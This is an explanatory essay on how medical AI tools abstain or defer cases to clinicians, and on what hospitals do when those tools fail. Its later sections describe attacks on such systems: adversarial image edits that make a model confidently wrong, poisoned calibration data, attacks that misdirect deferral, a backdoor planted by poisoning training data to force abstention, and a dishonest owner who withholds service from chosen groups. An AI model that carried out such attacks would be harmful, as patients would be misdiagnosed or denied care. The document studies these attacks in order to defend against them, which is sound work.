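*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces the basic rule to work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost c, a smaller amount that covers the clinician's time and the delay. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore abstain when

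1 − p > c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. At that value, the model answers only when one diagnosis has a probability above 0.8. It answers the same way at 0.88 as at 0.96, so a hospital mainly needs the model's probabilities to be accurate near the cut-off.

Medical errors are seldom equally serious. Suppose a radiologist's review of a head CT carries a penalty of 1, a false alarm 4 and a missed bleed 100. Answering "no bleed" has the lowest expected penalty only when the probability of a bleed is below 1%, and answering "bleed" only when it is above 75%. A radiologist should read every scan in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case, which suits hospitals because a review is a greater burden at 3 a.m. with one radiologist on duty than at noon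 with five.

A model that abstains can be described by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. In an illustrative set of 1,000 scans, the model is 99% sure of 700, 90% sure of 200 and 60% sure of 100. These figures are accurate, so it would make 7, 20 and 40 errors in the three groups. In this example, one error is as bad as reviewing five scans again.

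| Rule | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on answered scans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 67 | 6.7% | 67 |
| Abstain on the 60% group | 90% | 27 | 3.0% | 27 + 20 = 47 |
| Abstain on the 60% and 90% groups | 70% | 7 | 1.0% | 7 + 60 = 67 |

The last rule has the lowest error rate but costs as much as never abstaining. A supplier can make almost any model look accurate by letting it answer only the easy cases, so a buyer should ask for both the error rate and the cost.

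The algorithm in *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm* sorted 1,000 consecutive emergency head CTs into high probability of an urgent abnormality, low probability, and "no prediction". It declined to classify 168 scans, so its coverage was 83.2%. It misclassified about 53 of the other 832 (6.4%), including about 44 scans with urgent abnormalities that it placed in the low-probability group. Of the scans it declined, 32% showed a bleed or another urgent problem, compared with about 6% of the low-probability group. Placing declined scans at the end of the worklist would therefore delay many of the patients who most needed a quick reading.

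### Three ways to decide when to abstain

Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error, but in practice developers always have to estimate probabilities from data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated. Developers therefore need some other sign that a case is risky. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) lists three legitimate reasons to abstain: the input is unlike the training data, it is a rare kind of case within that data, or it is so ambiguous that even an ideal model would often be wrong.

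The simplest sign that a model should hand a case to a clinician is its own low confidence. Confidence is calibrated if the model is right on 90% of the cases to which it gives 90%, and so on. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head CTs in Würzburg. The prototype gave each answer a confidence score from 50% to 100%. Sending negative scans with scores below 60% to a radiologist added 73 reviews and caught three bleeds that the model had missed. Another 16 missed bleeds had scores above the cut-off, so the model was fairly confident about most of its misses. This result may be optimistic, because Tombach and colleagues chose and tested the cut-off on the same scans, all from one model of scanner.

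Hospitals often can't inspect how a commercial product works, but they can check its answers against other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeds and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 head CTs. The tool was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one model disagreed with it. If it had answered only on the 1,617 scans (55%) where all five agreed with it, its error rate would have fallen from 20% to 8.5% (138 errors).

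The 138 shared errors are a small percentage of all scans, as Fang and colleagues note, but they are 23% of the tool's 592 errors. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood, which confused all six models. Where bleeds were rare, checking the tool's positive results was more useful than checking its negative ones. With bleeds in 5% of patients, checking positive results produced false alarms on 0.14% of scans for a potential relative gain in accuracy of 38%. Checking negative results produced false alarms on 1.4% of scans for a gain of only 0.41%.

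Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate task, because a model with two possible answers has to divide its probability between them even if the scan shows the wrong body part, such as a knee. Detection software can summarise each scan as a list of numbers, measure how far that list is from those of the training scans, and abstain if the distance exceeds a set limit. This can detect differences that nobody thought to list, which a check on slice thickness or scanner settings would miss. But an unfamiliar scan is not necessarily difficult to interpret, and an otherwise ordinary scan with a tiny bleed looks familiar. Khashu recommends alerts for unfamiliar inputs but does not test how well they work.

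### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. It starts with a calibration set of past cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use for training. For each case, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct answer. With 99 calibration cases and an accepted error rate α of 10%, it takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, the set of answers for each new case includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.35.

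A scan with probabilities of 0.92 for "bleed" and 0.08 for "no bleed" gets the set {bleed}, and the system can answer. A scan with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both answers, so the system defers it to a radiologist. The guarantee is

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians also call this probability "coverage", but here coverage always means the share of cases that a model answers. According to *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), the guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is. A less accurate model produces larger sets and defers more patients.

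The guarantee is an average over all patients, which can hide serious failures. If 10% of patients have a bleed, a system could leave "bleed" out of the set for every one of them and still meet a 90% guarantee by including the correct diagnosis for everyone else. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* notes that one common scoring method tends to fall below the guaranteed rate on hard cases and exceed it on easy ones. A hospital can reduce this problem by calibrating separately on patients with and without a bleed.

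Clinical tests of the method are still small. *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy* applied it to spinal fluid from patients with suspected normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. At 91% confidence, 27 of 35 patients with the condition received a single, correct label. The model classed six people as having hydrocephalus alongside another condition. Four of the six had a biopsy, and three of those biopsies showed signs of Alzheimer's disease. An ambiguous result can therefore be informative, although four biopsies is a very small sample.

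The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have come in any order without changing the statistics. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee no longer holds when this assumption fails. Infrastructure faults easily violate the assumption. For example, if a scanner update sharpens every image, new scans are no longer exchangeable with calibration scans taken before the update. An attacker who alters an image violates the assumption deliberately. The guarantee therefore does not cover these faults and attacks, which is when a hospital most needs a fallback.

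### Learning when the clinician is likely to be right

Chow's rule treats every clinician's review as equally useful, but some cases are as hard for a radiologist as for the model. Learned deferral estimates both chances of being right. It passes a case on when

P(clinician is right) − P(model is right) > cost of deferral.

If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a faint shadow and the radiologist only 60%, deferring wastes time and makes an error more likely. If the model's chance is 95% and the radiologist's is 99%, deferring is worthwhile as long as the burden of a review is less than 4% of the harm from an error.

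CoDoC, an early medical system of this type, learned when to rely on an AI's reading of an image and when to rely on clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% on a large set of UK mammograms, but tested it only in hypothetical medical settings.

Later researchers have used real readings from radiologists. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help. Their system could answer alone, defer to a radiologist, or defer to a radiologist who also saw the AI's opinion. It reached 97.5% accuracy while deferring 38.2% of cases. The AI alone scored 92.0%, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI 92.3%. A conventional system that could only answer alone or defer to an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone.

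The size of that gain is doubtful. One version of the new system also reached 97.5% when its only input was which of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, was in question. Without the image or the AI's output, it could only assign each finding to a fixed type of reader. The conventional system could have learned much the same assignments, so its poor result may reflect a problem with training. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset.

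The reduction in work may also be smaller than it looks. Accuracy in this study is measured per finding, not per X-ray. If the deferral rate is also per finding, 38.2% means about five of the 14 findings. When the choice to defer depends only on the finding, the same five go to a radiologist on every X-ray, so a radiologist still has to open every image. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' opinions into one hypothetical reader, and the radiologists on a real night shift may be more or less accurate than that average.

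A learned rule can also go out of date because it relies on clinicians' past accuracy, which may fall if they are tired or out of practice at working without the AI. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) are attempts to build these human limits into the rule.

### A large test in breast screening

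In the Netherlands, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which Verboom and colleagues tested whether an AI could replace both readers when its certainty was high. They used 41,469 exams from 2003 to 2018. They chose the certainty cutoffs on half of the women and tested the system on the other half, which is fairer than using the same scans for both.

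The AI was certain about 38% of the exams and decided those alone. Two radiologists read the rest as usual, so their workload fell to 61.9% of normal.

| Measure, per 1,000 exams | AI decides when certain | Two radiologists read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 23.6 | 23.9 |

The certainty measure separated easy exams from hard ones. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest. But cancer was about as common in the uncertain exams (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain ones (9.8), whereas in the head-CT study urgent problems were far more common in the declined scans. A hospital has to measure how common disease is in the cases each tool declines before deciding how quickly someone should read them.

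Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. When radiologists are available, these women lose nothing, because they receive the standard double reading. If a staff shortage delayed deferred exams, they would wait longer than other women, even though nobody designed the system to treat them differently.

The test was retrospective, so it did not affect any woman's care. In clinical use, the AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram. One of the researchers told AJMC (2025) that the exact numbers would probably differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

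### Can language models decline a medical question?

A language model that can write "I don't know" may not do so when it should. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and question banks, removed details needed for a safe answer, and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of a sample of these altered questions. When the models abstained, they were right to do so 71.43% of the time, but they abstained on only 13.16% of the questions on which the reviewers would have.

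These percentages are exactly what a sample of 49 questions would give if abstaining was right for 38 and the models abstained on seven, five of them correctly. If the sample was that small, the figures are imprecise, but missing 33 of 38 is still a poor result. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are no longer current, but larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and one family of models abstained slightly less often with its reasoning mode on.

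Adding the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty more than removing vital clinical details did. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) similarly reports that an extra answer option could make models claim a question was unanswerable, even though they answered it correctly when the option was removed. Models can therefore abstain because of how a question is worded, and they can also answer when they lack the facts.

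Software around the model can do part of this job more reliably. If a question about a drug dose requires the patient's weight and kidney function, ordinary code can check that the record contains recent values for both, and withhold the question from the model if it doesn't. This would not help with a puzzling diagnosis, where nobody can list the necessary facts in advance.

### Confidence on hostile inputs

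An attacker who alters an image to turn "bleed" into "no bleed" can usually keep altering it until the model is confident in the wrong answer, because the software calculates the answer and the confidence from the same output. A confidence threshold then offers no protection. Calibration doesn't help either, since it describes how often the model was right on unaltered images.

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers, can fail more safely, but the sets can become too large to be useful. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested three conformal methods under strong attacks on two image datasets. The sets still contained the correct answer about as often as they should, but they grew to include nearly every possible answer. A head-CT tool that failed this way would return "bleed or no bleed" for almost every patient.

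Developers can prepare for attacks during calibration. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which the guarantee stays within a chosen tolerance. These conditions depend on how strong the real attack is compared with the one the developers prepared for. The calibration data also need protection, because *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* describes attackers who corrupt those data instead of the patient's image.

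Learned deferral gives attackers another target. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes small changes to an input that disrupt the choice of who handles the case. An attacker could use them to keep a difficult scan from reaching a specialist without changing the model's diagnosis. The paper proposes training the deferral rule against the worst permitted change, much as adversarial training does for the model.

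### Forcing a model to abstain

Sometimes an attacker wants the model to abstain. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked systems that answer only when they can prove that no small change to the image would alter the result. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. When the trigger appeared in an image, the proof usually failed, even if the model's answer was right. The share of images with a proof fell by up to 95 percentage points, and existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

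These experiments did not involve patients. In a hospital, the attack would send almost every case to the fallback, which may be staffed for only a few, but it would not cause wrong diagnoses. A more cautious rule for abstaining is easier for an attacker to trigger. Conformal systems are also vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that makes their prediction sets as large as possible.

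An attack that makes a model abstain on most queries is easy to notice. In *ConfGuard* (2026), a test on industrial maintenance software, an attack forced abstention on about 96% of queries. Selective abstention is much harder to detect. *Confidential Guardian* considers a dishonest owner who lowers a model's confidence for chosen groups of people to deny them service. In a hospital, this would hardly change the overall deferral rate, so staff would have to compare rates between groups of patients to notice it.

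### When 40 deferred scans become 240

An accident can overload clinicians as badly as an attack. In a hypothetical hospital group, an AI analyses 400 scans a day. Like the Dutch mammography system, it settles the scans it is confident about and leaves the rest to clinicians, who have time to read 80 a day. If a faulty scanner update changes the look of every image, the AI could hand them more scans than they can read.

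| | Ordinary day | After the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 400 | 400 |
| Deferral rate | 10% | 60% |
| Scans sent to clinicians | 40 | 240 |
| Scans clinicians can read | 80 | 80 |
| Unread at the end of the day | 0 | 160 |

The clinicians can handle a deferral rate of up to 20%, twice the usual rate. Once engineers have fixed the scanners, the clinicians have time for only 40 old scans a day on top of the new ones. The backlog from a one-day fault therefore takes four more days to clear, and the backlog from a three-day fault takes twelve.

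The hospital first needs a deferral alarm, which could sound when the model defers 12 scans in a batch of 50, compared with the usual five. Chance alone would set it off about once every 39 days. At a 60% deferral rate, it would sound after about 20 scans, or 72 minutes if scans arrive evenly around the clock. The alarm should show the rate for each scanner and software version so staff can trace the cause. It should also sound when the rate is too low. A hundred scans in a row without a deferral would almost never happen by chance, and could mean that a fault had made the model overconfident. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the agreement between their models over days and weeks for the same purpose.

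The alarm is also a reason to doubt the answers the AI still gives for the other 160 scans, because they came from the same faulty scanners. Clinicians should check some of these answers before relying on the rest. A small sample gives limited reassurance, since even 30 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

Capping deferrals at what clinicians can handle works on a busy day when the images are normal, but not during a fault. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an established method that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the abstention rate below a set limit. During a fault, a 20% limit would force the model to answer 160 scans that it would otherwise have declined, and would hide the rise in deferrals that should have triggered the alarm.

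Reading the deferred scans in order of priority is safer. The model's scores are a bad guide to priority because the fault has affected them too, but the hospital can use information from outside the image, such as whether the patient came from the emergency department, is drowsy or takes blood thinners. If 24 of the 240 deferred patients have a bleed, clinicians who read 80 scans in random order on the first day would find about eight of them. They would find 20 if the outside information put that many among the first 80. The worklist should label the remaining scans "unread", and the doctors who ordered them need to know that nobody has looked at them.

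The third requirement is a staffing trigger, which should depend on the deferral rate rather than the length of the queue. During the fault, ten deferred scans arrive each hour and clinicians read about three, so the queue grows by nearly seven an hour. Extra readers who take three hours to arrive will find about 28 scans waiting if they are called when the alarm sounds, but about 73 if they are called only at the 80th deferral, when the day's normal capacity is used up.

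The hospital would need three times the usual number of readers to keep up. If it can only double the number, which is enough to read 160 scans a day, it also has to postpone a third of all scans until engineers have reversed the update. If the AI's remaining answers prove unsafe as well, clinicians have to read every scan, and the hospital has to postpone 60% of them even with twice the usual readers. Managers should decide in advance which scans can wait and who has the authority to postpone them at night.

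## Clinicians as the fallback: skills, paper procedures and drills

Almost every fallback plan ends with a clinician doing the task without AI. Whether that works depends partly on how much skill the clinician has kept and partly on practical details, such as who calls the emergency department at 2 a.m. and which scan the radiologist opens first.

### Polyp detection after the AI arrived

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools draw a box around suspected polyps on the live video.

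Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study (Zhou, 2025).

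Once the tool was in place, the examination date randomly determined whether the doctor used it, so the same doctors switched back and forth between working with and without it. This makes the study unusually relevant to outages, because a doctor who loses the AI in an outage was probably using it the day before.

However, the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the later patients were all assigned to an examination without AI by chance alone. The study also did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, and doctors who hurry find fewer polyps. The detection rate was low throughout, at 25.7% overall against a US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who start from a higher rate.

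The proportion of women fell from 62% to 55%, and men had 1.78 times the odds of an adenoma, so this change probably gave the later group slightly more adenomas to find. After adjustment for this and the other measured differences, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower in the later group. Unmeasured differences could explain some of this drop.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection. Critics find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20% that only just missed significance and was almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per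 examination, but the whole study found only about 90 of them, and the margin of error includes a fall of nearly half.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to their critics in the journal correspondence *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. They also suggested that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If using the tool makes doctors worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways compares AI with an artificially weak alternative. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Nobody knows how much of that eight-point gap, if any, arose because doctors used to the tool did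 worse without it.

### Studies that found no loss

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no direct evidence of skill loss beyond the Polish study. But a single author chose the sources, and the review does not mention a relevant trial that had appeared a few weeks before the search. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Mori also signed the Polish team's reply.)

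*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained doctors, three who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. The study counted what each doctor found in their first 1,000 examinations without AI.

| Doctors | What they found | No earlier use of AI | After using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
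| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| 6 newly trained, 3 in each group (Orzeszko and colleagues) | An adenoma | 30.3% | 35.5% |

The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is consistent with no change, but also with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be close to the Polish fall. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian result also excludes polyps under 5 mm, where AI tends to add the most detections.

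The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the better detectors raised the average. Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss of skill, since the last phase came on average almost two years after each doctor's first colonoscopy in the study. Individual results varied widely. Of the six experienced doctors, three found more after the AI was removed and three found fewer, with one dropping from 36.1% to 28.5%. Chance produces swings like these, but an average change close to zero doesn't guarantee that every doctor can cope without the AI.

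Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the disagreement. They tested doctors who had permanently lost access to the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary. If so, clinicians would perform worst in the first hours or days of an outage, which is how long most outages last.

The study of new doctors is encouraging but very small, comparing three doctors with three others. Its margin of error, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the 6,000 patients as independent, but one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference. Those who trained with AI also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, and Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent prompts taught them to look more thoroughly.

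A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI but only 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough for a doctor to see without help, so the two groups of patients probably differed. Both sides accept that the study cannot show which explanation is right.

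Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation in aviation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The Polish team cites a different aviation study, in which manual skills declined. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which school pupils who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse alone than pupils who had never had it. A version that guided pupils through the steps avoided most of the harm. These pupils may be quite like trainee doctors, but they are not much like doctors with 28 years of practice.

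A hospital should plan for its clinicians' detection rate to drop by several points when they work without AI, at least at first. The studies don't prove this will happen, but they are far from ruling it out, and there is no comparable study of radiologists reading head CTs.

### Noticing that the AI is wrong

When the AI fails silently, clinicians have a harder job than if they were working alone, because they have to notice the failure while the AI still appears to be helping. Sánchez describes several experiments on this.

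In one study, ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find.

On these cases, readers overlooked about 29% of the cancers unaided, but 61% after the AI had missed them. The 61% figure is the one to use in a fault tree where a doctor is supposed to catch the model's error. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of announcing a failure, which takes only a telephone call. If a tool silently stops flagging anything, it misses every cancer. On these figures, readers would overlook 61 cancers in 100 while they believed the tool was working, and 29 once somebody told them it was off. The real difference would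 probably be smaller, since the researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors, and a reader who saw no prompts all day should become suspicious.

A wrong AI suggestion can do more harm than no suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

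The experiment used no real AI, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez also points out that real products make far fewer mistakes. That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because a tool that is nearly always right gives its users more reason to stop checking.

Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given deliberately wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given its ordinary advice. Every participant had taken the course, so there was no way to tell whether it had helped. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm whether doctors believed it came from AI or a human expert. The problem is partly how people take advice, and an old remedy is to write down your own opinion before hearing anyone else's.

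### Pathways rebuilt around the AI

A skilled clinician is not much use as a fallback if the hospital has removed the time, staff or equipment needed to do the work by hand. Carl Macrae's interview study, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, explores how this happens. Between August 2019 and August 2021, Macrae held 40 interviews with 35 people involved in healthcare AI in England. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters, seven came from technology companies and six were clinicians. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what informed people feared than of how often these problems occur.

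One fear is that a critical AI service might shut down permanently because the company behind it has closed. A hospital could not simply switch to a competitor's product, because each tool is specialised and the clinic has arranged its work around it. A downtime procedure that assumes the service will return by morning would not help, because the hospital would have to run the manual pathway for months while it bought, tested and introduced a replacement.

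Macrae calls the structures that stop such a failure from spreading "failure isolators". Participants wanted each AI to have a narrow, clearly specified function whose results the hospital audits routinely. Some clinicians preferred to use AI for conditions with several chances to catch a mistake, rather than those with one short window for treatment. They were most worried by "hard" triage, in which the AI removes apparently normal X-rays from the list and no human looks at them, and much less worried when, in one manager's words, "everything eventually gets a human report".

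The head-CT tool passes some of these tests because its function is narrow and a radiologist eventually reads every scan. But a patient with a growing bleed may not be able to wait for that reading. Containment therefore depends heavily on Macrae's other recommendation, to keep people and low-technology processes that can take over the function. But a hospital saves money by giving these up, and some people selling the technology may not see the danger. One developer told Macrae that the risks were minimal because "no one is going to deploy AI without supervision".

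### A downtime procedure for the head-CT tool

A downtime procedure is the written routine staff follow when a computer system is unavailable. Many hospitals have one for outages of the patient record system. An AI service needs its own because it can fail while the hospital's other systems work normally. For the head-CT tool, the steps could be as follows.

1. Detect the failure. Software can report a server that does not answer, but wrong answers need a comparison with the radiologists' reports. One clinician in Macrae's study suggested auditing 10% of images. Suppose the tool stops flagging anything at a hospital where ten scans a day show a bleed. A random 10% audit has a 35% chance of including none of them on the first day. Comparing every final report with its flag would reveal ten unflagged bleeds, and the radiologists have to write those reports anyway.

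2. Announce it. The duty radiologist declares the outage and one named person calls the emergency, stroke and neurosurgery teams. The message has to tell them what to do differently: "The head-CT alert has been off since 01:40. No call from us does not mean the scan is clear. Ring us about any patient who worries you." The start time matters because the failure may have begun hours before anyone noticed.

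3. Switch to the fallback. The worklist drops the AI's order and sorts by the urgency that the referring doctor entered. If it cannot show which scans the tool has analysed, the radiologist should turn the flags off altogether, since a mixture of checked and unchecked scans invites mistakes.

4. Prioritise. The radiologist needs to know which patients are drowsy, getting worse or taking blood thinners. Emergency doctors may have stopped writing this on the request form when the AI made it seem unnecessary, so somebody may have to ring and ask.

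5. Keep a record. If only the AI is down, the radiologist marks each report "read without AI". If the network is down too, staff need a paper log with the patient's identity, the time of the scan, the finding, and who heard about it and when. A read-only copy of the patient records, stored on a computer that works without the network, lets them look up allergies, drugs and earlier scans. It should display the time of its last update, because a six-hour-old drug list can be wrong.

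6. Restore the service. A known scan has to travel all the way to the worklist before the tool returns, and after an attack the hospital must also validate the tool again. Staff should announce the return as carefully as the failure. Otherwise some will go on telephoning while others have already started to trust the flags.

7. Clear the backlog. Radiologists read the unread scans first, in order of priority. Clerks enter the paper results afterwards, with a second person checking each patient's identity, as a result filed under the wrong name can outlast the outage by years.

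8. Check the decisions that clinicians made meanwhile. The restored tool can analyse the outage's scans as a second opinion. If there were 80 scans, eight of them with a bleed, a tool that raised false alarms on 5% of normal scans would flag about a dozen. The four or so disagreements with the radiologists' reports would take less than an hour to review.

The last step needs a different method if the tool itself was giving wrong answers. Its second opinion is unreliable until the supplier has found the cause, so another radiologist has to reread the scans, starting with those of patients whom the emergency department sent home. As after an attack, the review has to go back to when the fault began.

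Marking reports "read without AI" takes a few seconds and also creates the record of affected patients that most hospitals lack.

### One radiologist at night

The same fallback procedure can be adequate in one hospital and dangerous in another that uses the same software. Suppose a night service receives eight head CTs an hour from several hospitals, and a radiologist can read six an hour. The service employed two radiologists overnight until it bought the tool, then kept only one, because the tool moves bleeds to the top of the queue and everything else can wait until the day shift. The queue now grows by two scans an hour, so if the tool fails at 4 a.m., six hours into the night, 12 scans are already waiting.

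| Arrangement at 4 a.m. | Wait for a new scan that shows a bleed |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | A few minutes |
| One radiologist, AI working | About 5 minutes, plus the AI's own delay |
| One radiologist, AI off, scans in order of arrival | About 2 hours |
| One radiologist, AI off, scans the AI never analysed go first | About 5 minutes at once, 25 minutes after an hour |

Losing the tool would have made almost no difference with two radiologists. In the same outage, a single radiologist of equal skill who reads scans in order of arrival leaves a patient with a bleed waiting for two hours.

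The last row shows how much a better rule, reading new scans first, can help. The AI had already checked the 12 waiting scans and not flagged them, so they are less urgent than any new arrival. Under this rule, the wait for new scans stays short for a while, then grows as unchecked scans build up at two an hour. That leaves enough time to call in a second radiologist. One who can start reading from home within an hour would bring capacity to 12 scans an hour and stop the build-up. The rule fails if the tool had been giving wrong answers before anyone noticed, because its checks on the 12 waiting scans can't be relied on either.

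If nobody can come, the radiologist could glance at each new scan for a minute before returning to the full readings. That would take eight minutes of every hour, and the queue would grow by 2.8 scans an hour instead of two. A glance will find large bleeds but miss faint ones, so every scan would still need a full reading. This suggestion is untested, but a hospital could test it on old scans in an afternoon.

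A service that cuts its night cover because of an AI tool should spend some of the saving on an on-call reader who still interprets head CTs regularly. An agreement with another hospital is a weaker substitute, because if that hospital uses the same supplier, it may be short of readers on the same night.

### How ready are hospitals?

Most figures on readiness are about losing electronic records, not AI. Black Book, a market research company, surveyed 284 European buyers and found that 59% were confident of operating safely without records for 24 hours, but only 14% for 72 hours.

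A survey like this measures confidence, which may have little to do with performance. People who buy software would rarely have to find the paper drug charts at night themselves, and a market survey reaches only those who choose to answer. The drop between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because the same group gave both answers and general optimism should have inflated both. Real disruptions have also lasted longer than three days. The ransomware attack in San Diego disrupted hospitals for four weeks, and WannaCry did so for about one week.

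Official figures are older but cover events as well as feelings. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2016 that almost all the hospitals it surveyed had a written contingency plan for losing electronic records. More than half had experienced an unplanned disruption, and about a quarter of those hospitals had delayed patients' care as a result.

Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) examined 76 safety reports from US hospitals about periods when electronic records were down. In nearly half of the reports, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or had none to follow. The proportion across all outages is probably lower, because staff write such reports when something has gone wrong. Still, the finding suggests that a written plan is a poor measure of readiness and that a hospital would learn more from a drill.

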